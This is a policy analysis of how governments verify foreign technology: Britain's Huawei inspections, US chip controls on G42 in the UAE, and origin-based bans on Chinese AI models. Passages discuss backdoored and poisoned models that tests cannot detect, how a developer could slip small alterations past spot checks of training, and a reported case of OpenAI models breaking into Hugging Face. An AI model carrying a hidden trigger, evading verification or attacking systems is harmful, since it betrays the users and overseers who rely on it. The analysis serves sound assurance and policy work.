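The US government put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, in May 2019. In May 2020 it also restricted Huawei's ability to use American technology and software to make chips anywhere in the world. After studying the effects, the NCSC updated its advice to operators on 14 July (NCSC, 2020). According to *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense*, Huawei would have to redesign its products around different chips, and the NCSC thought it would be very difficult to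 establish that these were secure enough. The inspectors' knowledge of the existing products would be much less useful for the new ones.

The sanctions also threatened the centre directly. It was part of Huawei's British company and so was on the Entity List too, which meant Huawei might be unable to send it products and designs to inspect. 5Gradar's *Special Huawei report* quotes the NCSC's conclusion that the new rule "prevents the functioning of the UK's security mitigation strategy". In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the list. This allowed the inspections to continue but did not solve the problem with the chips.

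*The UK's New Way on Huawei*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that the new advice was based on Huawei's ability to function as a supplier, not on a changed view of China's intentions. Britain's allies had also been pressing it to exclude Huawei, so ministers may not have acted on the technical argument alone. The timing gives Huawei's denial some support, since years of known defects had not led to a ban but a change in American trade rules did. The technical argument is still sound, because Britain's case for using Huawei's equipment assumed that the products would stay much as the inspectors knew them, and a third country's government could make that assumption false.

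### Removal by 2026

In October 2022 the government made the removal a legal requirement for 35 operators. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) gives the deadlines as the end of 2023 for removing Huawei from the core of their networks and the end of 2027 for removing it from 5G altogether. Huawei could still supply up to 35 per cent of the full-fibre access network, so Britain still needed inspections. The Board's 2021 report appears to be the last it has published.

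BT missed the 2023 deadline, according to ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024). By March 2026, Huawei was completely out of BT's 5G radio network and largely out of its 4G one, according to BT's technology chief, Greg McCall, as reported in The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026). Vodafone expects to finish by mid-2027, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Vodafone's UK rip and replace of Huawei kit going to plan*.

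Outsiders have to rely largely on such statements. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, said it held no list of breaches in *Freedom of Information request* (2026), an April reply to a member of the public. It collects information on the operators' progress for the minister, who decides whether they have complied.

Changing supplier has been slow and expensive. BT put its cost at £500 million, according to City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*. Vodafone says that at sites with older Huawei equipment, it has to replace that equipment before it can add 5G. Tarre (2026), in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals*, reports that the work has taken longer than expected and cites an industry analyst who blames the work for London's poor 5G.

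### What the inspections achieved

The centre told operators about hundreds of flaws that they could then repair or guard against. In 2019 it delayed giving Huawei the full details of one serious problem so that Britain could protect its networks first. The NCSC saw the discoveries as a sign that the arrangement was working, and said it could give even limited assurance only because the centre had made the defects "fairly well understood". By this reasoning, a buyer may be safer with a product whose many faults it knows than with one nobody has examined.

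The same work could never have led to a certificate of safety. A team of about 40 people aimed to evaluate each relevant product every two years, while Huawei issued patches that changed large parts of the software. In 2019 the four operators between them used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to study each one. Finding a flaw also gave the centre little idea of how many remained, and the NCSC thought products the centre had not yet examined were highly likely to have new ones.

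### Applying the method to AI models

The software that loads and runs an AI model is ordinary code, which a centre like the one in Banbury could inspect and build. The model's weights, by contrast, correspond to Huawei's binary, since they are what actually runs. The nearest thing to their source code is the training data together with the training program and its settings.

A hash is enough to show that the buyer is running the file the inspector examined, which was more difficult to show for Huawei's equipment. Examining the file is harder, because nobody can read weights the way programmers read source code. The centre could count unsafe functions because programmers know which ones they are and can recognise them in a binary. Nobody has a similar list of dangerous weights. Even an inspector with all the training data could not use it to work out how the finished model would behave.

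Rebuilding a large model to check where it came from is also impractical. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can change the result. With standard 32-bit numbers, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because rounding removes the 1. Subtracting first gives 1. Thousands of chips training a model together may add their results in a slightly different order each time, and the small differences grow as training continues. Developers can force a fixed order, but this slows training and usually requires the same hardware and software. A full repeat would also cost about as much as the original training.

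A developer could instead save the model at many points during training and let an inspector repeat a few stages chosen at random. If the developer had secretly altered the data in ten of 1,000 stages, an inspector who repeated 50 stages would have about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one altered stage. The inspector would also have to accept small differences due to rounding, so a careful cheat might keep the effect of each alteration small enough to pass.

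Successfully repeating the training would prove only that the declared data produced the weights. The data might still contain something harmful, just as Huawei's genuine source code was full of flaws. An inspector would have to recognise something like the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used among many millions of others.

AI developers usually withhold their training data. Huawei's source code was also a trade secret, but it let British inspectors keep the code in a building that both sides had approved, so secrecy need not rule out inspection. Huawei agreed to this, and paid for it, because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain. Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing for the Qwen model it downloads, so a government that wanted Alibaba's training data would have much less to bargain with. It might have more influence over Moonshot, whose latest licence requires large hosting companies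 to sign an agreement.

Researchers who inspect downloaded weights have advantages over the Banbury inspectors, who could get little help from researchers in other countries because they had no evidence that Huawei sold the same software elsewhere. Every buyer of an open-weight model can get the same file, so a flaw found in Singapore is also in the London copy. Researchers can study the file without the developer's consent, and sanctions cannot remove their copies.

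A government loses these advantages when the supplier keeps the weights on its own servers. To inspect Composer 2, for example, it would need Cursor's permission, and would then have to show that the model customers were using was the one its inspectors had examined. The centre had much the same problem with Huawei's binaries.

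## American chips and Chinese base models in the United Arab Emirates

In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the American government has mostly distrusted the buyer, whereas the government at Banbury distrusted the supplier and inspected its products. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, wants very large numbers of American AI chips, and officials in Washington have worried that China could end up using them. The two sides have dealt with this through contracts, export licences and audits, which control who uses the chips and for what.

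### G42's break with its Chinese suppliers

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its ruler. By early 2024, American officials had many concerns about the company. Deccan Herald's *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*, a reprinted New York Times article, lists among them Huawei equipment, a stake in TikTok's owner ByteDance, and ties to BGI, a Chinese genetics company with blacklisted subsidiaries. One G42 executive had worked for Yitu, a Chinese surveillance firm. A congressional committee had asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42.

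The company's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that "We cannot work with both sides" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

*The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington institute CSIS, is the fullest public account of what G42 did next. G42 told the institute's researchers, who visited the country in late 2024, that it had sold its stakes in ByteDance and two other Chinese technology firms and had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. A G42 representative admitted that much of this equipment had already lost a lot of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched G42 remove and discard Huawei equipment. This is better evidence than G42's word alone, although Microsoft also wanted the deal to go ahead.

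The sale of the shares is less convincing. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that they went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. CSIS calls this more of a reorganisation than a true divestment. The removal of Huawei equipment also applied only to G42. The state telephone company, e&, kept working with Huawei while owning 40 per cent of Khazna, the G42 company that builds Microsoft's AI data centres in the country.

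### What the agreement with Microsoft requires

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". No government is a party to it, but Microsoft (2024) says it was developed "in close consultation" with the US and UAE governments.

The public knows its terms mainly from the companies' statements and from what officials and executives have told journalists. Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), a reprinted Reuters article, gives the most detail on customers and penalties. Together with G42's own policies and the American licences, the known obligations are:

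| Obligation | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Stop using Huawei equipment | Microsoft, on visits to G42's sites |
| Protect data centres against intruders and hackers, to American standards or better | Microsoft, and contractors who also work for the US Defense Department |
| Find out who the customers are, and refuse any on the US government's screening list | G42 first, then Microsoft |
| Prevent Chinese firms from using Microsoft's technology to train AI models | G42 first, then Microsoft |
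| Use none of it for surveillance, and ask before sharing it with other governments or armed forces | Microsoft |
| Keep records of licensed chips, accept inspections and report breaches | The US Commerce Department |

Microsoft can audit G42's use of its technology, and a joint compliance committee meets every quarter, according to Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024). If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. It would not have to rely on Emirati courts and could seize G42's assets in many countries, which makes the agreement stronger than an ordinary promise. But arbitration is usually private, so G42 could be penalized for a breach without other customers or Congress hearing of it.

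Microsoft is also an odd choice of inspector. It owns part of G42, and Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) points out that Microsoft will recover much of its investment from G42's payments for cloud services. A serious finding against G42 would therefore cost Microsoft money. But Microsoft needs export licences for its own data centres in the UAE, so it would also lose a great deal if it hid a breach and Washington found out. A month before the deal, an American review board sharply criticised Microsoft's security after Chinese hackers accessed senior officials' data.

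The rules for model weights were much less settled. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the agreement did not authorise the transfer of AI models or chips. Smith told Reuters that a second phase might include weights, which Microsoft could protect in a "vault within a vault", meaning a separate part of the data centre with its own physical barriers. At the time, no American regulation restricted the export of models.

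By November 2025 Microsoft was using chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, so copies of some of the most valuable American model weights appear to be in the country, though on Microsoft's machines. The agreement's protections against theft therefore matter to American developers as well as the American government.

### From export licences to a temporary exemption

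Export licences give Washington more direct control over the chips. Under its early licences, Microsoft built up computing power in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s. In September 2025 the Commerce Department allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more, under stricter safeguards. The actual number of chips is smaller, because the A100 dates from 2020 and each of the Nvidia GB300s Microsoft planned to send is several times as powerful.

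G42 had to wait longer for its own supply. In May 2025 the US and UAE governments announced a partnership that included a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, beginning with a 1-gigawatt data centre. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* promised "robust US security standards" and a joint working group to monitor progress, but did not specify a number of chips. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* puts the limit under the partnership at 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year.

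Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that the first approvals under the new arrangement, in October, went only to American companies operating in the UAE, such as Oracle. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) dates G42's approval to 19 November 2025. G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It did not list the requirements, which the department was still discussing with the companies.

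Some of the controls are known from other sources. G42 keeps regulated chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, with restricted access, staff screening, constant monitoring and separation from its other systems. It told CSIS that it had voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from a standard American catalogue for government computer systems. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, says the arrangement also involves regular audits (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). The CSIS researchers toured one of the data centres and found no reason to dispute the claim that its security matched American commercial practice. But they doubted that commercial security would be enough against a determined state, and they couldn't judge the controls properly without more technical detail.

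In February 2026 G42 announced a further set of controls, the Assurance Compute Framework. It would check the location of each regulated chip, use cryptography to track how the chips were working, and let the authorities monitor both continuously. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an American under-secretary of state, told Congress the framework could give policymakers "total transparency". G42's announcement was more cautious, describing the framework as something the company intended to develop and giving no completion date.

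Even once the framework is working, it will have to produce trustworthy evidence from buildings that G42 controls. Intel and AMD don't promise that a server's signed reports can withstand an attack by someone with physical access to the server, so American officials would still need inspectors, cameras, or some other reason to trust the owner.

Then, in July 2026, the Commerce Department began letting G42 and its cloud company, Core42, receive these advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027 (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply again to keep this status. The rule does not explain what becoming a U.S. company would involve. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, received the same exemption with no expiry date.

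The exemption removed paperwork, but it may also have weakened a means of control, because a licence lets the Commerce Department attach security conditions to a particular sale. The only such condition the July rule lists for G42's chips is that an approved organisation must receive and use them. General bans on certain users and uses still apply, and G42 may have other commitments that neither government has published. The expiry date is the clearest remaining source of pressure on G42.

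That pressure seems to be working. According to TNW, Bloomberg has since reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment, and the sources described no final decision. American ownership would give Washington more legal power over the company, but the chips would stay in the same buildings, and many of the same people would run them.

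### The dispute over the terms

Supporters judge the arrangement largely by what might have happened without it. Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, called Microsoft's investment a "positive development" because it had pushed Huawei out. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* argues that, in the longer term, a country that supplies the Gulf's AI infrastructure may be able to build in its own safeguards and so influence the rules that others adopt.

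Microsoft executives told CSIS researchers that customers who had built their systems on its cloud would find it very expensive to return to Huawei. The researchers were sceptical. G42 was already buying chips from several companies and wanted its software to hide the differences between the chips, which would make it easier to change supplier. Emirati officials said they were staying with the Americans because American technology was better. If they are right, the arrangement depends on American technology staying ahead.

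Critics reply that Congress and the public have to take much of this on trust. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in May 2024 that Congress had received no comprehensive briefing on the Microsoft agreement. The House Select Committee on China asked for an official intelligence assessment and wanted the government to delay the deal until it had one. FDD (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank critical of China, mentions a report that G42 took part in a technology transfer but notes that the report was unconfirmed.

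There is also a political objection. According to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security For Sale*, Emirati officials and companies invested half a billion dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business four days before the president's inauguration. The report identifies at least ten later decisions that benefited the UAE. Helberg denied that the investment had bought access to chips, saying that the United States wanted to export them anyway. TNW notes that there has been no finding of improper conduct. Still, published audit results, of which there are very few, are more valuable when the official who decides whether a buyer is complying may have other reasons to approve it.

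Even outside reviewers may have helped to build what they review. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026), a paper on how to export American AI safely, cites G42's framework as an example. The paper discloses that members of its team helped design G42's Regulated Technology Environment while working at another firm. Those members probably know the controls better than most outsiders, but a sceptical government would want someone else to check the controls.

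The published arguments don't settle whether G42 is complying. A breach could occur without any chip leaving its approved building, for example if G42 rented computing power to a Chinese company through an intermediary. Customer screening is meant to catch this, but it depends on G42 identifying the real customer. Screening is also expensive, and a G42 executive told CSIS that the cost of compliance was driving customers to competitors with looser rules. This gives G42 a reason to do less screening.

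The Emirates have their own reasons to distrust the United States. Core42 told the CSIS researchers that its encryption would prevent foreign governments from reading Emirati data on Microsoft's cloud, even if a court ordered Microsoft to hand it over. That protection relies on confidential computing, so the Emirates must still trust American chip makers. Emirati officials also complained that American rules kept changing. "As a partner we need stability," one said. Eighteen months later, Anthropic switched off its two best models to comply with an American order. Any Emirati company that used them would have lost access, regardless of its own conduct.

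### K2 Think, an Emirati model with a Chinese base

In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), in Abu Dhabi, and G42 released K2 Think, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. It is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The developers started from the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open-weight model. They trained it further, mainly on mathematics, programming and science, and offered it to the public on hardware from Cerebras, an American chip company.

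By then G42 had given up Chinese equipment and shares in Chinese companies, but it still used Chinese models, and none of the published terms required it to stop. Microsoft's agreement bars Chinese firms from training models on Microsoft's technology, but this restriction does not cover an Emirati university that adapts a Chinese model. G42's policy of avoiding companies on the American screening list would not necessarily apply either, because anyone can download Qwen without a contract with Alibaba.

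Qwen2.5 had already weakened the argument for American technology. When Alibaba released it in late 2024, senior executives at two leading American AI firms told one of the CSIS researchers that it had made them dramatically reassess how far ahead the United States was. Within a year, Abu Dhabi was using it as the base for one of its best-known models.

MBZUAI and G42 were much more open about the base than Cursor was. Their technical report named it, and they published K2 Think's weights, so an outsider could confirm the origin by comparing the two sets of weights. The main gaps in the evidence are elsewhere:

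| Layer | Supplier | Government with leverage | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Cerebras | United States, through export controls and its power over the company | Mostly the manufacturer's own statements |
| Starting weights | Alibaba | China, until Alibaba released them | The full weights, but not the data behind them |
| Further training | MBZUAI and G42 | UAE | The technical report and the finished weights |
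| Online service | MBZUAI and G42, on Cerebras systems | UAE and United States | Its answers, with no proof of which weights produced them |

An outsider who downloads K2 Think avoids the uncertainty in the last row but still inherits whatever Alibaba's training left in the model. The technical report includes tests of whether K2 Think refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, which are useful for a chatbot but can't rule out a backdoor with a secret trigger.

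MBZUAI built the next version, K2 Think V2, released in early 2026, on its own K2-V2, a model with 70 billion weights that it had trained from scratch. A buyer of the new version no longer has to trust Alibaba's weights, but would have to examine the training data to learn whether it included answers from other companies' models. This greatly changes what an assurance case for K2 Think would have to cover, but it makes no difference under the July 2026 rule on chips, which approves organisations and doesn't mention the models they run.

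Suppose an Emirati ministry ran the original K2 Think on American chips in G42's Regulated Technology Environment. Inspectors could confirm that the chips were in the right building, that the ministry was an approved user, and that no Chinese company had access. These checks would give the same result whether Qwen's weights were clean or contained a backdoor. They protect the United States against losing control of its chips, but the ministry also needs to know whether the model will leak its documents or give it bad code.

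G42's commitments cover how models behave in one respect. In September 2024 Microsoft announced that G42 was adopting Microsoft's responsible AI policies, partly because of commitments G42 had made to both governments. These include security plans for training and deploying models, and "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The announcement gives no test results and does not mention a special check for models with a foreign base. G42 would also be testing its own products, so a customer who distrusted it would need to repeat the tests.

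G42 plans to track its chips cryptographically, which the company says will help to verify the "integrity, origin, and authorized application" of the work they do. If the tracking includes a hash of each model's weights, an inspector could tell whether a cluster was running K2 Think or its successor, but not how either model behaves.

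## Laws that admit or exclude components by country of origin

A government that cannot establish how a component behaves can still exclude it if it came from a rival country. The most detailed American rule of this kind, issued by the Commerce Department in January 2025, bans Chinese and Russian technology from two systems in new vehicles, one of which is the software for automated driving. Several people who want to restrict Chinese AI models now cite this rule as a precedent.

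### The connected-vehicle rule

The text is in *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau fears that China or Russia could use a supplier to collect data from American cars or to control the cars remotely. Its main argument is that the law in both countries lets the government compel companies under its jurisdiction to cooperate with its intelligence services.

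The bureau considered regulating six systems, including battery management and driver assistance, but settled on two after companies urged it to narrow the list. A vehicle connectivity system lets a car communicate by radio at frequencies above 450 MHz, which covers mobile networks, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. An automated driving system can perform the whole task of driving for a sustained period, so the definition excludes ordinary lane-keeping software.

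| Ban | Starts with |
|---|---|
| Importing or selling cars with Chinese or Russian software for connectivity or automated driving | Model year 2027 |
| Importing Chinese or Russian connectivity hardware | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts with no model year |
| Sales of connected cars by makers under Chinese or Russian control, whoever supplied the parts | Model year 2027 |

For automated driving, the rule covers only the software, so a carmaker can still fit a Chinese laser sensor. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control also can't run commercial self-driving services in the United States, which keeps out Chinese robotaxi companies. The rule does not apply to vehicles over 10,000 pounds.

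### How the rule decides where software comes from

The ban applies if someone subject to China or Russia "designed, developed, manufactured, or supplied" the software, and the definitions set no minimum share of the work. The rule counts a company as Chinese if it has its headquarters or main place of business in China, if it is organised under Chinese law, or if Chinese owners control it. Control can come from a majority or dominant minority of the votes, seats on the board or a contract, even if the owner has never exercised it. The rule therefore treats Volvo Cars, a Swedish carmaker with a Chinese majority owner, as under Chinese control.

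The definitions give fairly clear answers for a product with many contributors:

| Contribution to the software | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A German supplier's subsidiary, incorporated in Shanghai, writes part of it | Yes |
| A Chinese citizen writes part of it as an employee in Munich | Not for that reason alone |
| An American start-up writes it, and a Chinese investor holds 30 per cent of the votes | Yes, if the stake lets the investor decide important matters |
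| Chinese programmers contribute to a public open-source library | No, unless someone has modified the library for a private product and not shared the changes |
| A Chinese company supplied a part before 17 March 2026 | No, as long as no company under a rival government's control has altered or maintained it since |

The last two exceptions would have odd results for AI models. The rule defines open-source software as software whose complete "human-readable source code" is available. An open-weight model would probably fail this test, because weights are not readable source code. The exception for older parts might apply if weights count as software, which the definitions don't specify. In that case, an American company could adapt Kimi K2.5 for a self-driving car, because Moonshot released it before March 2026 and can't alter a downloaded copy. Using Kimi K3, which came out in July, would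 be illegal.

That cut-off makes sense if the main danger is a supplier that can keep changing its product, but it does not protect against a backdoor already in the older file.

### Declarations and exceptions

A carmaker must send the bureau a Declaration of Conformity at least 60 days before it first imports or sells a model year with the regulated software. The declaration identifies the vehicles and certifies that nobody subject to China or Russia made the software. The carmaker must also certify that it has investigated its supply chain, and that it or a third party holds the evidence. For software, the evidence must at least list the author, supplier, component and date of every proprietary addition. A company officer or other authorised person signs the declaration, and a false statement can be a crime.

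The bureau first proposed that companies submit a full bill of materials and a list of the outside computers that the hardware contacts. The final rule instead requires companies to keep their records for ten years and produce them on request. This costs less and protects trade secrets, but the bureau will normally see a supplier's evidence only if it asks. The rule treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so a carmaker can't escape it by choosing not to question its suppliers.

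These declarations don't cover how well the software drives or how secure it is. A software update requires a new declaration only if it makes the stated origin wrong, so an update could change how a car behaves without the bureau hearing of it.

Behaviour matters when a company wants an exception. The bureau can publish general authorisations for low-risk transactions, but companies under Chinese or Russian control may not use them. Those companies, and anyone else whose transaction isn't covered, can apply for a specific authorisation. The applicant must describe the software's function and security standards, and how far the applicant can keep the Chinese or Russian government out of its design and supply. The bureau then weighs the risks of data theft and remote control, normally within 90 days, and may demand audits or a bill of materials as a condition of authorisation.

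A specific authorisation therefore needs something close to an assurance case. But the bureau does not publish its decisions, so other carmakers and foreign governments can't learn what evidence persuaded it.

### The order against DeepSeek and other American measures

No general American law bans Chinese AI models. The broadest federal measure so far is a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order that covers one developer, DeepSeek. The order is dated 24 July 2026 and appeared in the Federal Register on 20 October. It requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the order does not apply to private businesses or individuals.

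DHS used a 2018 law on federal supply chains. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains the procedure. A council of officials reviews public and secret information about a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for itself, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The government did not issue its first order under the law until 2025.

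Most of the risks DHS lists concern DeepSeek's online service and phone app. The company's servers are in China, the service collects personal information, and researchers found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app. The order states only that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". But it also bans third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". If that phrase includes an American company's private copy of the weights, the ban extends well beyond the online service and app, which most of the evidence concerns.

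Agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to request an exception. If counted from July, that period ended about four weeks before the order became public, though the agencies may have received it earlier. A request must give a compelling reason, such as harm to an agency's essential work, and describe any alternative safeguards. China's foreign ministry said the United States was stretching the concept of national security too far.

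Other American measures have very different legal standing:

| Measure | Status | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Connected-vehicle rule | In force | Connectivity and automated driving in cars |
| DHS order on DeepSeek | In force | Federal civilian agencies |
| December 2025 law on DeepSeek | In force | Intelligence agencies' national security systems, as TechCrunch describes it |
| Bans in New York, Texas and Virginia | In force | State governments |
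| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | A bill in April 2026 | Devices that the federal government issues |
| No Adversarial AI Act | A bill in October 2026 | Models from all rival countries in federal systems |
| The two House committees' exclusions | Recommended in November 2026 | Federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure |
| Sanctions for distilling American models | Threatened by officials in July 2026 | Chinese developers |

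John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, sponsors the No Adversarial AI Act. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), he presents it as the next step after the DHS order, which does not cover Alibaba's or Moonshot's models. Some state measures go further in restricting private use. One state's order bars anyone from using DeepSeek over the state's wireless networks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

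### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Booz Allen and the chairmen of the two House committees want to exclude Chinese models from government work and critical infrastructure. The best argument for this is that a state might use a backdoor against a target like a ministry or a power grid, and no available test can rule one out. Government and infrastructure buyers can also usually afford an American model, so they give up little by refusing a Chinese one. This argument doesn't depend on Booz Allen's measurements of insecure code, which are shaky.

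The exclusion would be hard to confine, because code that a start-up writes with a Chinese model may later end up with a defence contractor. It would also fail to prevent some of the harm that worries the chairmen, because a ban on buying Chinese models would not stop attackers from downloading them. The House Homeland Security Committee cites break-ins at South Korean banks in autumn 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

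The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the government to test AI models before restricting any. Its August 2026 commentary in Just Security, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, argues that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies, and that a ban could not recall weights people have already downloaded. The commentary proposes common standards for jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and political bias in both American and foreign models. Test results would inform any restrictions, which could follow the connected-vehicle rule and cover a category of models and uses. The government could also ban a single company, as it did with the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky in June 2024.

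The tests could be quick. The commentary, written by someone who worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department and saw the testing first-hand, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then went unpublished for months. It estimates that a strong testing programme would cost $60 million a year. It also notes that Microsoft hosts some Chinese models but tells customers it has not evaluated them, so even basic public results would help buyers.

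A model with a well-hidden trigger could pass every one of these tests, so the claim that the presence of a backdoor is measurable is the commentary's weak point. Its further claim that no Chinese model would come close to meeting the standards is too sweeping, because nobody has written the standards and GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models in CAISI's tailored attacks.

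Fedasiuk prefers disclosure to a ban. Dozens of websites offer copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, and customers can reach the online services through intermediaries. A ban broad enough to be effective could also cover thousands of derivatives whose developers have no connection with Chinese intelligence. He suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could require AI services to disclose where they process and store data, similar to nutrition labels on food. He also suggests that customers should be able to find out where a base model was trained when that matters for their work.

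His proposal for federal contractors is stricter. It would ban models that process data on servers in a rival country or accessible to one. A contractor could therefore run Qwen on its own machines but could not send requests to Alibaba. The DHS order may not distinguish between downloaded weights and the online service in this way.

Fedasiuk admits that disclosure "will catch the negligent, not the indifferent", because many start-ups will choose the cheaper model regardless of the label. According to the CNAS commentary, a label means little without test results. A bank that learns its assistant is built on a Chinese model still doesn't know whether to stop using it, but it at least knows which model to test. Cursor's customers didn't know that in March 2026.

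Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia at the time, took the most permissive position. The CNAS commentary quotes him telling Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". An industry letter of 27 July 2026 on open-weight models does not mention China. Nvidia gains from the spread of these models because it sells the chips that run them, but there is a good argument for open use that doesn't depend on Nvidia's interests.

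Lawfare gives the best example of how excluding components by country can hamper defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own hardware, so no sensitive data left the company. It used the model to examine more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A ban on Chinese models would have delayed the defence without hindering the attack, which came from American models.

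The case is a weaker argument for using any open model anywhere. Hugging Face has unusual expertise, and it used GLM-5.2 to study records of an attack, not to run a payment system. A company without that expertise may not know what to restrict or how to notice a bad result.

Fedasiuk and the CNAS commentary both accept tighter rules for sensitive government work and suggest using the legal powers behind the connected-vehicle rule. Fedasiuk would also require models on American cloud services to meet minimum safety scores, which he expects many Chinese models to fail. The main disagreement is about ordinary businesses, where Chinese models save the most money and a foreign state has the least reason to attack any one user.

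### The cost of removing Huawei and ZTE

The House chairmen's strongest evidence for acting early is the American programme to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about both in 2012, but telephone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress eventually had to fund a programme of about $5 billion to replace it.

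Congress provided $1.9 billion in December 2020, but the telephone companies' approved costs came to $4.98 billion. Congress did not cover the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024, twelve years after the warning. In August 2026 a House investigation still found gaps in the government's effort to remove Chinese telecoms risks from American networks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks*).

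The $5 billion shows that late removal is expensive, but a ban in 2012 would have saved less than that. The same companies would have had to buy more expensive equipment or do without. The ban would have avoided only the cost of buying and installing networks twice.

Some differences between models and radio masts make models less expensive to replace, and others make them more expensive. Replacing Qwen requires no work on towers, and a company that has kept its application separate from the model might switch quickly. DoorDash's six-month estimate and Cursor's reliance on Moonshot's weights suggest that other companies could not. Renamed models are also harder to find than radio masts, which is a good reason to record models' origins now, even for a government that has not decided whether to ban anything.

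### European and Chinese rules

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that would let it restrict "high-risk suppliers" in 18 critical sectors, such as energy and transport. Unlike the connected-vehicle rule, which names China and Russia, the proposal names no country. The Commission would have to assess a country before designating it, including whether its law makes companies report newly found software flaws to the state. Suppliers from a designated country, or under its control, could then lose access to important parts of European networks. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove listed suppliers' equipment.

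This procedure is slower than the American one, but it requires the Commission to give reasons that a court or a foreign government can examine. In principle, Europe could also use it to designate a country other than China. The reasons would concern the country's laws and conduct, though, so the Commission could still exclude a supplier without finding a fault in its product.

China combines rules on origin with tests of behaviour. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) apply to services for the public in mainland China, and exempt a company that uses a model only internally. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In a 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee told providers to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and produce acceptable answers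 to at least 90 per cent. Much of the test concerns political content, so a pass is better evidence that a model complies with censorship than that its code is secure.

The same document instructed providers building on another company's model to choose one already registered with the authorities. Foreign developers could in theory apply for registration, but the Financial Times reported in November 2024 that a senior Chinese official had warned the process would be long and difficult. Apple turned to Alibaba for a model for the phones it sells in China.

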